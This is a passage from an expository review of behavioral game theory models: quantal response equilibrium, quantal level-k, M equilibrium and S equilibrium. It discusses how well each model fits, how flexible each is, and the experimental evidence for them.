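| 1 | 50 | 98 | 74 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 50 | Almost 100 | 75 | 0.37 |

The precise half are already so accurate at a payoff difference of 1 that they can hardly improve when the difference is higher, and the other half never improve. A single λ can therefore fit the higher difference only by falling, which makes it look as if people become less precise when more is at stake.

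Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, gives the general formula. If m people have precisions λ₁ to λₘ and the payoff difference is Δ, the fitted value is

λ = (1/Δ) × q⁻¹((1/m) Σ q(λᵢΔ)),

where q(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and q⁻¹(P) = ln(P/(1 − P)). For positive x, the curve q becomes flatter as x rises, so people with a low λ pull the average down more than people with a high λ pull it up. The fitted value is therefore always below the average λ, which is 2 in the example, unless everybody has the same λ. It approaches the average as Δ shrinks and the lowest λ in the population as Δ grows. With more than two actions the bias is not certain, but it appeared in 93 per cent of Golman's 8,013 simulations.

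Golman illustrates the problem with a game in which one action always pays 1 more than the other. People chose the better action 90 per cent of the time, which gives a fitted λ of 2.2. The same result could come from a population in which half the people have a λ of 1.39 and half have a λ of 461. If all payoffs were a hundred times smaller, people with a common λ of 2.2 would choose the better action 50.5 per cent of the time. The mixed population would choose it 75 per cent of the time, which gives a fitted λ of about 108.

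This is a problem for any study that estimates precision game by game from population frequencies. Some of the variation in Zhu and colleagues' estimates could come from a stable mixture of people, but that would not explain why people took longer to decide in complex games.

We could replace the mixed population with one imaginary person whose choice probabilities always equal the population's average. Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, calls this person a representative agent and shows that one generally exists. But when people follow different logit rules, their representative agent does not follow a logit rule. In games with enough actions, the agent's payoff shocks cannot be independent and identically distributed, even if every real person's shocks are.

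The average keeps the four properties of regular QRE. For example, if everyone chooses better actions more often than worse ones, so does the population as a whole. Differences in λ therefore can't explain the choices in game g2, where people chose B 88 per cent of the time although regular QRE predicts that Y is the most common choice.

Wrong beliefs about other people's λs don't help either. B never pays less than R, so everyone in a subjective QRE expects opponents to choose B at least as often as R, whatever their λs. The earlier argument about g2 then applies, so nobody should choose B more often than Y.

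### What repeated choices reveal

To learn whether people differ, we have to count each person's choices separately. Suppose 100 people choose between A and B ten times each, and half of all choices are A. Everyone might choose A with probability 0.5, or half the people might choose it with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2.

| | People who choose A 0–2 times | 3–7 times | 8–10 times | Variance of the count |
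|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 0.5 | 5 | 89 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Half 0.8, half 0.2 | 34 | 32 | 34 | 10.6 |

In general, if each person makes n independent choices and the probability p varies between people with mean p̄, the variance of the count is

np̄(1 − p̄) + n(n − 1)Var(p).

The first term is the variance when everyone has the same probability. The second comes from differences between people and is zero if we have only one choice per person.

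A variance between the two values in the table is harder to interpret because different populations can produce it. If people with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 draw a new type halfway through, the variance is 6.1. It is also 6.1 if people never change type but have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. We can separate these populations by comparing each person's count in the first five choices with their count in the last five. The correlation between the two counts is 0.49 if people never change and zero if they draw a new type.

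To estimate a person's λ, we also need choices that are difficult enough. At a payoff difference of 1, someone with a λ of 4 has an 83 per cent chance of making no mistakes in ten choices, so we could rarely tell them apart from someone with a λ of 8. At a difference of 0.25, they would choose the better option 73 and 88 per cent of the time, respectively.

### Quantal level-k

Stahl and Wilson's 1994 study already combined levels with noise. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, call the combination quantal level-k. If Q(s; λ) is the logit response to an opponent who chooses according to s, the levels are:

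| Level | Choice probabilities |
|---|---|
| Level-0 | Every action equally likely |
| Level-1 | Q(level-0; λ₁) |
| Level-2 | Q(Q(level-0; μ); λ₂) |

Here μ is the precision that level-2 players expect of level-1 players, which may differ from level-1 players' true precision, λ₁. The model has five parameters, including the shares of levels 1 and 2.

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared models on ten data sets covering 142 games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to about nine tenths of the games, used it to predict choices in the rest, and repeated this with different splits. Testing on separate games matters because a model's fit was a poor guide to its predictions. One of the versions they compared had the fifth-best fit but only the 14th-best predictions.

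Models with only noise predicted some data sets better than models with only levels, and others worse. Quantal level-k, which has both, usually did best. The scores below are powers of ten, so a score of 90 means the choices were 10⁹⁰ times as likely under the model as under random play.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | 1 | About 90 |
| Quantal level-k | 5 | 108.7 |
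| Poisson cognitive hierarchy with logit noise | 2 | 110.5 |
| Quantal level-k with a level 3 and one λ | 7 | 113.5 |

In the third model, all players share one λ, and those above level 0 have correct beliefs about how noisily lower-level players choose and about the relative proportions of the lower levels. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend this model because it has far fewer parameters than the best-predicting model and predicts almost as well.

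Wright and Leyton-Brown also question what the parameters of quantal level-k mean. With payoffs in cents, the typical estimates were 0.16 for λ₁, 0.56 for λ₂ and only 0.05 for μ, so level-2 players seem to greatly underestimate level-1 players. Suppose each point in the A/B game is worth ten cents. Level-1 players then choose A 69 per cent of the time, but level-2 players expect them to choose it only 56 per cent of the time, and so choose A themselves 85 per cent of the time. With correct beliefs, level-2 players would choose A 40 per cent of the time. Players whom the model classifies as level-2 can therefore make the level-1 choice more often than level-1 players do. They suggest that the estimate of μ may be low because level-2 players also expect to meet level-0 players.

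The estimated share of level-0 players was also surprisingly high, at 32 per cent in quantal level-k. In the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model without noise, the average level was between 0.70 and 0.76, about half the usually recommended 1.5. With noise, it was 1.12.

In centipede games, players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let the prize grow. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) finds that in these games, too, a cognitive hierarchy with noise fits better than either a hierarchy or noise alone, regardless of how people enter their decisions.

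In *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) had people bid for an object worth the higher of two numbers, when each bidder saw only one of them. People made 11 bids against others and then 11 against their own earlier bids, without feedback. Heterogeneous QRE reproduced the general pattern of bids, and adding level-k or cognitive hierarchy beliefs improved the fit. The researchers fitted the models to the first 11 bids and used them to predict the rest. All the models correctly predicted little change, so this was a useful check against overfitting but a weak test of which model is right.

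None of these comparisons shows that a person keeps the same level from game to game. Wright and Leyton-Brown put all the data from each game in either the fitting set or the test set, but the same person's choices could appear in both sets. They assumed that the population has the same distribution of levels in every game, which can be true even if individual people change levels between games.

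### Levels in a repeated game

A researcher can check whether a person's belief and choice are both close enough to what a type predicts, instead of estimating a probability for every type. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, did this with 394 students at Purdue University. The students played 25 matches of a repeated prisoner's dilemma against changing opponents, with a 75 per cent chance after each round that the match would continue. Before each match, they chose one of ten complete strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. In the first and last matches, they also stated how common they thought each strategy was.

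A tolerance η limits errors in both beliefs and choices. Level-1 players believe that all ten strategies are about equally common, meaning that if the strategies were exactly equally common, their stated belief would earn at least 1 − η times the payment for an accurate answer. Their strategy must also earn at least 1 − η times as much as the best reply to their belief. The same limit applies to level-2 players' choices. Their belief, however, must be within η of some mix of the strategies that level-1 players might use, which are those within η of the best reply to uniform beliefs.

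If η is too small, almost nobody fits either level, and if it is too large, almost everybody fits both. Gill and Rosokha chose the η at which the most people fit exactly one level, which was 0.113 for the first match and 0.118 for the last.

| | First match (%) | Last match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 only | 14.7 | 7.6 |
| Level-2 only | 20.1 | 32.7 |
| Both | 34.5 | 25.6 |
| Neither | 30.7 | 34.1 |

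Stated beliefs are essential here because always defecting can be a good reply to both a level-1 and a level-2 belief. Unlike a mixture model, the method needs no assumed distribution of errors, and it can count people who reason in some other way as "neither". But it leaves a large group of people who fit both levels. The researchers chose η to give as many people as possible a single level, so the 35 and 40 per cent who have one are the highest shares the method could produce.

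The students shifted towards level-2 between the first and last matches, and the shift remained when Gill and Rosokha used other tolerances. It may reflect learning about opponents rather than deeper reasoning. Where cooperation paid least, always defecting was a good reply to uniform beliefs, so a student who had met many defectors and expected to meet more could count as level-2 without having worked out what a level-1 player would do. The totals also don't show who changed, since they are consistent with all of the students who started at level-2 staying there and with none of them doing so.

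### Telling mixtures from switching

To find out whether people switch types between games, we need to see them play the same game more than once as well as different games. Suppose two types are equally common. In each game, one action belongs to each type, and people choose their own type's action 90 per cent of the time. Two choices by the same person then match the same type 82 per cent of the time if the person's type is fixed. If people keep their type between games with probability s and otherwise draw a new one, the rate between games is

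0.82s + 0.5(1 − s).

A rate of 66 per cent between games could mean that s is 0.5, or that nobody ever switched and people chose their own type's action only 78 per cent of the time. Repeated plays of one game can separate these explanations, because the rate within a game should be 82 per cent in the first case and 66 per cent in the second.

This comparison assumes that a person's type stays the same within a game and that errors in successive plays are independent. A habit of choosing one action would raise the rate within a game and make switching between games look more common than it is. The experimenter should withhold feedback and vary the order of the games, because otherwise a change between two games might be a change over time.

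A switching model also needs more parameters. With three levels and a common λ, a model with fixed types has three parameters, two for the shares of people at each level and one for λ. Adding a single probability that a person keeps the same level makes four. If the chance of moving from each level to each other level can differ, there are nine. If those chances also depend on the game, the model can fit almost any pattern of changes, so the researcher has to specify in advance which features of a game make people switch.

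Assuming the same λ for everyone can make people appear to switch levels when they do not. Someone who always chooses at random may match level-1 in one game and level-2 in the next, and a model that gives this person the same λ as everyone else may count these errors as changes of level. The model therefore has to let λ vary between people, which requires many choices per person, including some with small payoff differences.

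Hyndman and colleagues' experiment comes close to the design needed to separate changes of level from errors. Cooper and colleagues did not repeat any version of a game, so their estimate of how many people switch levels depends more on the assumed form of the errors. Stated beliefs would also help to separate the two.

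## Set-valued prediction and M equilibrium

Every share, λ or switching probability that a researcher can choose after seeing the data makes a model more flexible. One response is to predict a region of choice frequencies in advance, which shows how much the theory allows, and M equilibrium does this without any parameters.

### The set behind a point prediction

In the A/B game from the earlier sections, if 57 per cent of people choose A, a researcher can fit that frequency exactly with a logit QRE with λ = 1. If 64 per cent had chosen A, a higher λ would have fitted equally well. The table shows every frequency of A that each model could have fitted.

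| Model | Frequencies of A it can fit (%) |
|---|---|
| Level-k with any mix of levels | 0 to 100 |
| Level-k with a Poisson distribution of levels | 50 to 62.5 |
| Logit QRE with any λ | 50 to 66.7 |
| Any regular QRE | 50 to 66.7 |

Goeree and García-Pola argue that we can't judge a good fit without knowing the size of this range. Readers can't work out its size when researchers also choose between response rules or between distributions of levels.

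Researchers can avoid choosing λ after seeing the results by preregistering it, or by estimating it from some games and using it to predict others, as Wright and Leyton-Brown did. Goeree and García-Pola answer that a test would still not reject a preregistered model over a range of results. Suppose a researcher commits to λ = 1, which predicts 57.1 per cent, and then observes 100 independent choices. A test at the 5 per cent level would accept anything from about 47 to 67 per cent, a wider range than all regular QRE cover together.

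This answer is weaker than the original objection. With 10,000 choices, the test would accept only 56 to 58 per cent, whereas the range allowed by a free choice of λ does not shrink with more data. Preregistration and tests on new games therefore solve the problem for researchers who use them. Researchers can also use the restrictiveness measure of Fudenberg and colleagues to assess how much a model can fit, without replacing the model with a set-valued theory.

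### Two conditions on payoff rankings

An M equilibrium consists of a set of choice frequencies and a set of beliefs. Goeree and Louis require two things of every σ in the choice set and every ω in the belief set. For each player and any two actions j and k:

- Monotonicity: if πⱼ(ω) < πₖ(ω), then σⱼ < σₖ.
- Consequential unbiasedness: πⱼ(ω) < πₖ(ω) exactly when πⱼ(σ) < πₖ(σ).

Here π(ω) is the expected payoff given the player's belief, and π(σ) is the expected payoff given how the others actually choose. Under the first condition, people choose an action more often if they believe it has a higher expected payoff. Under the second, their beliefs about how often others choose each action can be wrong but must imply the correct payoff order for all of the player's own actions. Both sets are as large as these conditions allow and include their boundaries.

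The reasoning behind the second condition is that people have no need to correct a belief if correcting it would not change how they rank their actions. In a prisoner's dilemma, for instance, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so every belief meets the condition.

The first of Goeree and Louis's matching pennies games shows how to find the sets. The row player's payoff comes first.

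| | Column player chooses A | Column player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses A | 20, 10 | 10, 60 |
| Row player chooses B | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

Let q be the probability that the row player chooses A, and p the probability that the column player does. For the row player, A earns 20p − 10 more than B, so A is better if p is above 1/2. For the column player, A earns 10 − 60q more than B, so A is better if q is below 1/6. The Nash equilibrium is at p = 1/2 and q = 1/6.

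If p is above 1/2, A is better for the row player, so monotonicity requires q to be above 1/2. But B is then better for the column player, which requires p to be below 1/2, a contradiction. If p is below 1/2, B is better for the row player, so q must be below 1/2. The column player chooses A less than half the time only if B is at least as good, which requires q to be at least 1/6. The choice set therefore contains every combination with p between 0 and 1/2 and q between 1/6 and 1/2, which is one sixth of all possible combinations.

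The belief set is larger, at 5/12 of all possible pairs, because the row player only has to believe that p is below 1/2 and the column player that q is above 1/6. A column player who expects A 90 per cent of the time is badly wrong, since q is at most 1/2, but still knows that B is the better reply.

### How large the sets are, and what fills them

With K actions, there are K! possible orders of choice frequency, and each takes up an equal share of the choice simplex. All the frequencies in one M equilibrium must have the same order, apart from ties, so in almost all games a choice set covers at most

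1 / (K₁! × K₂! × … × Kₙ!)

of all combinations for n players. With three players and three actions each, this is 1/216, or less than half a per cent. A game can have several M equilibria, but their choice sets together cover at most 1/K! of all combinations, where K is the largest number of actions any player has. Once we fix how the others choose, a player's actions have only one order of payoff, and only 1/K! of that player's possible frequencies match it. Belief sets have no such limit. If every player has an action that is best whatever the others do, the belief set can contain all beliefs.

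The limit on the total is weaker in the symmetric games that researchers often use. If we assume that all players choose with the same frequencies, we cannot vary one player while holding the others fixed, so the argument for the limit fails. In two of Goeree and García-Pola's games with three actions, regular QRE can reach 58 and 67 per cent of the choice triangle, so an average that falls inside that region is weak evidence for the model.

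This region is also the union of the M-equilibrium choice sets. Goeree and Louis prove that in games where ties between payoffs are rare, almost every point in the choice sets is a regular QRE for some response rule, and every regular QRE lies in one of the sets. To construct the rule, we plot each action's frequency against its expected payoff. Because actions with higher expected payoffs are chosen more often, we can draw a rising curve through the plotted points. If people choose each action with probability proportional to the curve's height at its payoff, we get exactly the frequencies we plotted.

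An example from Goeree and Louis's 2018 draft shows why the result concerns the union of the sets. A matching pennies game has two choice sets, which cover 1/6 and 1/18 of all combinations. If people choose each option with probability proportional to a power of its expected payoff, and the power can differ between players, the resulting QREs fill both sets.

Goeree and Louis conclude that regular QRE can be falsified and that the critique by Haile and colleagues therefore has no force. But Haile and colleagues proved their result for shocks that can violate monotonicity. Goeree and Louis show how much monotonicity rules out, and a researcher still has to justify assuming it.

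M equilibrium allows many beliefs that QRE excludes, but these beliefs must still rank the actions correctly, so it allows almost no additional choice frequencies. The main exception is games with duplicate actions, where regular QRE requires people to choose the duplicates equally often but M equilibrium does not restrict the relative frequencies of actions that tie.

### Five versions of one game

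Goeree and Louis tested the theory with five matching pennies games. The first is the one above, and each later game adds 40 points to some of the payoffs in the game before it.

| Game | Change from the previous game |
|---|---|
| 2 | The row player gets 40 more if the column player chooses A |
| 3 | The column player gets 40 more if the row player chooses A |
| 4 | The column player gets 40 more if the row player chooses B |
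| 5 | The row player gets 40 more if the column player chooses B |

None of these changes affects the difference in payoff between a player's own two actions. Nash equilibrium, level-k, cognitive hierarchy and logit QRE with a constant λ therefore each predict the same play in all five games, as do the versions of logit QRE in which people have different λs or underestimate each other. The M-equilibrium sets are also the same in all five games.

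Groups of 16 people at the University of Cyprus played each game for eight rounds, with a new opponent each round. In every round they stated a belief, then saw what their opponent had done. The stakes were small, since a choice that earned 10 more points paid only four euro cents more, and only if the computer picked the game rather than the belief question for payment.

In *Online Appendices B–G for M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis report that average choices differed significantly in seven of the ten possible pairs of games, and average beliefs in eight. Beliefs also differed from actual choices in all five games. People chose the best reply to their stated belief 65 per cent of the time. All the average choices and beliefs fell inside the M-equilibrium sets.

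M equilibrium permits these changes but does not predict them, because it does not explain why play should move from one part of the set to another. One clue is that neither choices (p = 0.09) nor beliefs (p = 0.64) differed significantly between games 1 and 5, although every payoff is 40 points higher in game 5. The Luce ratio rule, which belongs to regular QRE and does respond to added constants, wrongly predicts that the column player's rate of choosing A rises from 33 to 42 per cent.

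Risk aversion is a possible explanation. In game 2, the row player gets 60 or 10 points from A and 50 or 20 from B, so A is riskier. Someone who values payoffs by their square roots would prefer A only if the column player chose A more than 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in game 1. For such people, the middle games differ from game 1, while game 5 is almost equivalent to it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against models in which only differences in points matter, but a QRE or level-k model with risk aversion might still explain the results.

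### Differences between individuals

The same appendix contains tests for differences between people. If everyone in a role had the same probability of choosing A, the number of As in eight rounds would follow a binomial distribution. Goeree and Louis rejected this at the 1 per cent level for both roles in four of the five games. In game 2 the evidence was weaker (p = 0.046 for row players and 0.076 for column players).

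They also compared people's stated beliefs round by round. In every game and both roles, some people consistently gave higher probabilities than others, and these differences were highly significant. Some of the differences may reflect experience, because people met different opponents and saw different results.

M equilibrium allows differences between people without predicting them, because it restricts only average choice frequencies. Goeree and Louis consider it an advantage that these differences, and the order and framing of the games, cannot invalidate a set-valued theory. But restricting only averages is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know which people will differ or whether those differences will last.

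### Several M equilibria in one game

Goeree and Louis also studied symmetric games with three actions, which people played for 15 rounds. In the first, the payoffs to you are:

| | Opponent chooses R | Opponent chooses B | Opponent chooses Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| You choose R | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| You choose B | 160 | 30 | 10 |
| You choose Y | 10 | 40 | 30 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose Y. Yet R beats Y whenever the opponent chooses R more than one time in eight, and in all these cases B beats R. Working through the other orders gives four M equilibria:

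| Actions from most to least common | Share of the choice triangle (%) | Share of possible beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| B, R, Y | 15 | 77 |
| B, Y, R | 3 | 6 |
| Y, B, R | 2 | 6 |
| Y, R, B (next to the Nash equilibrium) | 1 | 11 |

Average choices and beliefs were both in the first of these sets, far from the Nash equilibrium. The second game subtracts 5 points from every payoff in the left column and 25 from every payoff in the middle column, and adds 170 to every payoff in the right column. Payoff differences and the four sets stay the same, but this time the average choices fell outside all four sets.

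Y looks more attractive in the second game because it can earn up to 200 points instead of 40. Goeree and Louis suggest that people failed to coordinate, with some playing one M equilibrium and some another. To check this, they used an algorithm to sort the stated beliefs into seven groups and calculated the average choices in each. In five groups, the average choices were in or very close to the set that matched the beliefs.

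This supports monotonicity, because people with different beliefs tended to choose accordingly. It is weak support for the equilibrium part, which requires players' beliefs to rank actions correctly given what the others actually do. If researchers can explain any average outside the sets by dividing people among several equilibria, they lose much of the precision that comes from having small sets. Goeree and Louis also find that the sets match both games almost perfectly if people care about each other's payoffs, with a weight of 1/3 on an opponent who earns less and −1/7 on one who earns more. This adds two parameters, and choosing them after seeing the data would raise the same objection that motivated the theory.

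In a third game, logit QRE cannot reach the region where B is most common and Y least common. To enter it, the path from random play to the only Nash equilibrium would have to pass a point where people choose R and Y equally often, but Y pays more than R at every such point. Yet groups accounting for 62 per cent of choices were in this region. This result counts against logit, but other regular response rules can reach the region.

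A fourth game has six pure-strategy equilibria, and the economist Andrew McLennan had predicted that people would not settle on any of them. In the game's only symmetric M equilibrium, R is the most common action, and people did mostly choose R. However, R never pays less than the other actions, and logit QRE also predicts that it will be the most common.

### A version with one parameter

Because M equilibrium predicts only regions, researchers can't use it to calculate how likely a set of choices is. Goeree and Louis therefore developed µ equilibrium, in which people choose the best, second-best and worst of three actions in the proportions 1 : ε : ε². People always choose the best reply when ε is 0 and choose at random when ε is 1. A game can have several µ equilibria for the same ε, so equally precise people can behave differently.

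The log-likelihood of the 1,680 choices in the four games was −1,530 under µ equilibrium, −1,784 under logit QRE and −1,846 under random play. When Goeree and Louis estimated each model on one game and applied it to another, µ equilibrium did better than random play in 11 of 12 cases, compared with four for logit QRE. But they matched each person to the µ equilibrium closest to that person's choices in the game, so the predictions used some of the data they were supposed to predict. Logit QRE has only one solution for each λ in these games, so its predictions could not be selected this way.

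### Sets that are too large or too small

Suppose A pays 10 dollars and B pays nothing, whatever the opponent does. Nearly everyone would probably choose A, but as Goeree and García-Pola point out, M equilibrium requires only that people choose it at least half the time. The M equilibrium set has to include almost random play because a logit QRE with a λ close to zero is a regular QRE. The set would be the same if A paid ten cents, since only the order of payoffs matters.

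For the same reason, M equilibrium does not make one of QRE's better predictions. In the matching pennies game from the section on QRE, a larger prize for Up against Left should lead the row player to choose Up more often. M equilibrium would allow the frequency of Up to fall from 90 to 55 per cent, because both frequencies lie inside the sets.

The sets can also be too small, as in Goeree and García-Pola's game g3. The table gives your payoffs.

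| | Opponent chooses R | Opponent chooses B | Opponent chooses Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| You choose R | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| You choose B | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| You choose Y | 20 | 40 | 100 |

If r, b and y are the frequencies of the three actions, R pays more than B when y is above b, R pays more than Y when r is above b, and B pays more than Y when r is above y. If B is the least common action, R pays most and must be the most common, so r is above y. But then B pays more than Y, although people choose Y more often. If B is the most common action, R pays least and must be the least common, so Y pays more than B, although people choose B more often. If B is in the middle, the less common of B and R pays more, which is also a contradiction. Only equal frequencies avoid a conflict, so the choice set and the belief set each contain a single point, at which every action has probability one third.

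People chose R 14 per cent of the time, B 38 per cent and Y 48 per cent. Their average beliefs were 21, 34 and 46 per cent. Goeree and García-Pola reject equal frequencies for both choices (p < 0.001) and beliefs (p < 0.005). But the 240 choices came from only 16 people, and if each person counted only once, the choices would not differ significantly from one third each.

In g3, monotonicity fails because people chose B far more often than R, although B had a slightly lower expected payoff. Goeree and García-Pola instead blame the requirement that beliefs rank all of the opponents' actions correctly, which they consider unrealistic. But the average belief produces the correct ranking, since Y has the highest expected payoff, R the second highest and B the lowest under both the stated beliefs and the actual choices.

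Like regular QRE, M equilibrium can't explain game g2, where 88 per cent of choices were B. The argument against regular QRE in that game used only the order of payoffs and frequencies, so it also applies to M equilibrium.

### Independent tests

Few people outside the original research group have tested M equilibrium. Smith's (2025) master's dissertation at Auckland University of Technology, *To QRE or not to QRE?*, compares it with QRE and noisy belief equilibrium. Smith notes that the two newer theories have rarely been compared with QRE outside the papers that introduced them. The dissertation derives relationships between the three theories in games with two actions per player and compares their one-parameter versions in matching pennies and chicken. This work is theoretical, so it can't show which theory describes people best.

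Friedman and Ward's data, though collected for another purpose, offer a partial test of M equilibrium. Player 2's biased beliefs contradict both QRE and noisy belief equilibrium. M equilibrium allows player 2 to expect mostly Up when X was large and mostly Down when X was small, as long as player 1 did choose the expected action more often. But player 1 split so evenly between the two actions that a shift of a few percentage points could decide whether the data fit M equilibrium.

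## S equilibrium and its experimental test

The sets in M equilibrium can be too large because they include almost random play. They can also be too small because beliefs must rank every action correctly. Goeree and García-Pola propose S equilibrium to correct both problems. In S equilibrium, beliefs only have to identify the best action, and a parameter ε limits how often people choose any other action. The S refers to Reinhard Selten, who studied how the possibility of small mistakes affects which equilibria are believable.

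### Agreement on the best action

Like M equilibrium, an S equilibrium pairs a set of choice frequencies with a set of beliefs. For a given ε between 0 and 1, every σ in the choice set and every ω in the belief set must meet two conditions for each player and each action j:

- Action j falls short of the highest expected payoff under ω exactly when it falls short of it under σ.
- If action j does fall short, people choose it less than ε times as often as the most common action: σⱼ < ε × max σₖ.

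As in M equilibrium, the sets are as large as possible and include their boundaries.

The first condition is a weaker form of M equilibrium's consequential unbiasedness. If Y is in fact the best action and B the second best, a person may believe that R is second best, as long as they know that Y is best.

The second condition puts no order on the worse actions, so people may choose the worst action more often than the second best. Like M equilibrium, it doesn't restrict the relative frequencies of actions that tie for best.

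With only two actions, knowing the best one is the same as knowing the whole ranking. The two theories then differ only in ε, and as ε approaches 1 their sets become the same.

### The entrant and the incumbent

Goeree and García-Pola illustrate the definition with the game from Selten's chain-store paradox. An entrant decides whether to enter a market, and an incumbent decides whether to fight. The entrant's payoff is listed first.

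| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Entrant enters | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent acquiesces. In another, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. The second is hard to believe, because fighting is a best reply only if the incumbent is certain that the entrant will stay out.

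Let p be the probability that the incumbent fights and q the probability that the entrant stays out. The incumbent's expected payoff is 1 − q higher from acquiescing than from fighting, so fighting is worse whenever entry has positive probability. The second condition then requires p < ε(1 − p), which is equivalent to p < ε/(1 + ε). The entrant gets 3(1 − p) from entering and 2 from staying out, so entering is better if p is below 1/3.

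With ε = 1/3, p must be below 1/4. Entering is then always better, so q must also be below 1/4. The choice set contains every combination in which both probabilities are at most 1/4, which is one sixteenth of all combinations. The belief set is much larger, with a third of all pairs of beliefs, because the entrant only has to believe that the incumbent fights less than a third of the time, and the incumbent may believe almost anything.

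With ε = 2/3, p can be as high as 2/5. The incumbent can then fight by mistake so often that the entrant does better to stay out, which creates a second equilibrium.

| | Incumbent fights | Entrant stays out | Share of all choice combinations (%) | Share of all beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant usually enters | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 2/5 | 13 | 33 |
| Entrant usually stays out | 1/3 to 2/5 | 3/5 to 1 | 3 | 67 |

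If the incumbent fights exactly a third of the time, the entrant is indifferent and may do anything. Goeree and García-Pola disregard this case because it forms a line with no area, and real play would hardly ever fall exactly on it. The second equilibrium exists only if ε is above 1/2, so raising ε can add a new kind of behaviour as well as enlarge the existing sets.

### How large the sets can be

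A single choice set can cover at most the following share of the frequencies open to a player with K actions:

ε/(1 + ε) × 2ε/(1 + 2ε) × … × (K − 1)ε/(1 + (K − 1)ε).

The set reaches this size if one action is best whatever the other players do. For three actions and ε = 1/6, the limit is 1/7 × 1/4 = 1/28, or 3.6 per cent of the choice triangle. The set is then a four-sided patch that runs from one corner of the triangle, where everyone chooses the best action, to a point where 75 per cent do and 12.5 per cent choose each of the other two actions.

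For three actions and ε = 1/2, the limit is 1/6, the same as in M equilibrium. Above that value, S equilibrium can allow more than M equilibrium. Goeree and García-Pola prove that every regular QRE belongs to an S equilibrium for some ε, so if no S equilibrium can explain a behaviour, regular QRE cannot either.

For a set of frequencies in a symmetric game to qualify under S equilibrium, every action chosen at least ε times as often as the most common one must be a best reply to those frequencies. In game g3, where M equilibrium allows only equal frequencies, people chose R 14 per cent of the time, B 38 per cent and Y 48 per cent. Against this play, the payoffs are 61.2 for R, 59.2 for B and 66.0 for Y, so only Y is a best reply. With ε = 0.8, Y is the only action chosen often enough to be tested, so the frequencies qualify. With ε = 1/6, R and B must also be best replies, so the frequencies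 do not qualify.

A small ε can also reduce the theory to an exact Nash prediction. In the A/B game from the earlier sections, A is the best reply only if people choose it less than two-thirds of the time. But A is at least twice as common as B only if people choose it at least two-thirds of the time. With ε at or below 1/2, the only symmetric prediction is therefore the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which people choose A exactly two-thirds of the time.

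The same thing happens in the five matching pennies games from the previous section. If ε is below 1/5, only the Nash equilibrium remains, but Goeree and Louis report that average choices were far from it. S equilibrium can explain those results only with a larger ε. The value that suits one group of games may therefore be quite wrong for another.

### Thirteen games

Goeree and García-Pola tested the theory with 141 people in 16 sessions, six in a laboratory and ten online. The sessions used 13 symmetric games with three actions, ten for two players and three for three players. The games include G2, G3, g2, g3 and g7 from earlier sections.

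People played most games for 15 rounds and three games for seven, with changing opponents. In every round, they chose an action and used sliders to state how likely they thought each of their opponent's actions was. They then saw what their opponent had done. A computer randomly selected either the game or the belief question for payment, so they could not use one to insure against the other. The average payment was about 27 Australian dollars, including a fixed fee.

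Games g9 and g10 gave a further test of fixed levels. In both, R is the best reply to random play and to itself, so every player above level 0 should choose R.

| | Choices of R, B, Y (%) | Average belief in R, B, Y (%) |
|---|---|---|
| g9 | 58, 15, 27 | 43, 27, 30 |
| g10 | 8, 89, 3 | 15, 70, 15 |

In g10, most people chose an action that no player above level 0 would choose, but it was a sensible reply to what the others were doing, and S equilibrium allows it. In g9, R was common in only one of the two sessions. S equilibrium allows this too, because the game has several choice sets and each group may settle in a different one, though the theory doesn't predict which one a group will settle in.

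A group that sees 15 rounds of results can learn which action pays best, and this would tend to produce the agreement between beliefs and choices that S equilibrium requires.

### Hit rates and areas

A theory that predicts a large region will contain most results by chance. Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, proposed a score that takes this into account:

predictive success = hit rate − area.

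The hit rate is the share of observations inside the predicted region, and the area is the region's share of all possible outcomes. A theory that allows every outcome has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 1, so it scores 0. A theory that predicts a single point and is always wrong also scores 0. If observations were spread evenly over all possible outcomes, the hit rate would equal the area on average, and every theory would score about 0.

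Goeree and García-Pola compared S equilibrium with the region covered by all regular QRE and the region covered by level-k with any mix of levels. They set ε at 1/6 for all 13 games together.

| | Hit rate | Area | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| S equilibrium | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Regular QRE | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Level-k | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

S equilibrium scores about 37 per cent higher than QRE, although the paper's text gives 44 per cent. The two theories have almost the same hit rate, so the difference comes from S equilibrium's smaller area. Part of this advantage is due to ε rather than to the theory's weaker assumptions about beliefs. The researchers could choose ε after seeing the results, while the QRE region includes everything from random play to almost perfect play. A version of QRE with the same limit on errors would also have a smaller area.

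They also chose a separate ε for each game, ranging from 0.07 to 0.88. With these values, S equilibrium scored higher than QRE in 12 of the 13 games and higher than level-k in ten. However, this gives S equilibrium 13 adjustable numbers, while the two rival regions have none. The pooled result is therefore better evidence because it uses a single ε, though it would be stronger still if the researchers had fixed ε before running the experiment.

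The hit rate in each game is a whole number divided by the number of people who played it, such as 6/9 or 13/16. The rates therefore seem to measure the share of people, not sessions, whose choice frequencies fell inside the S-equilibrium set. On this reading, 58 per cent of people were inside the sets.

### Two ways to measure flexibility

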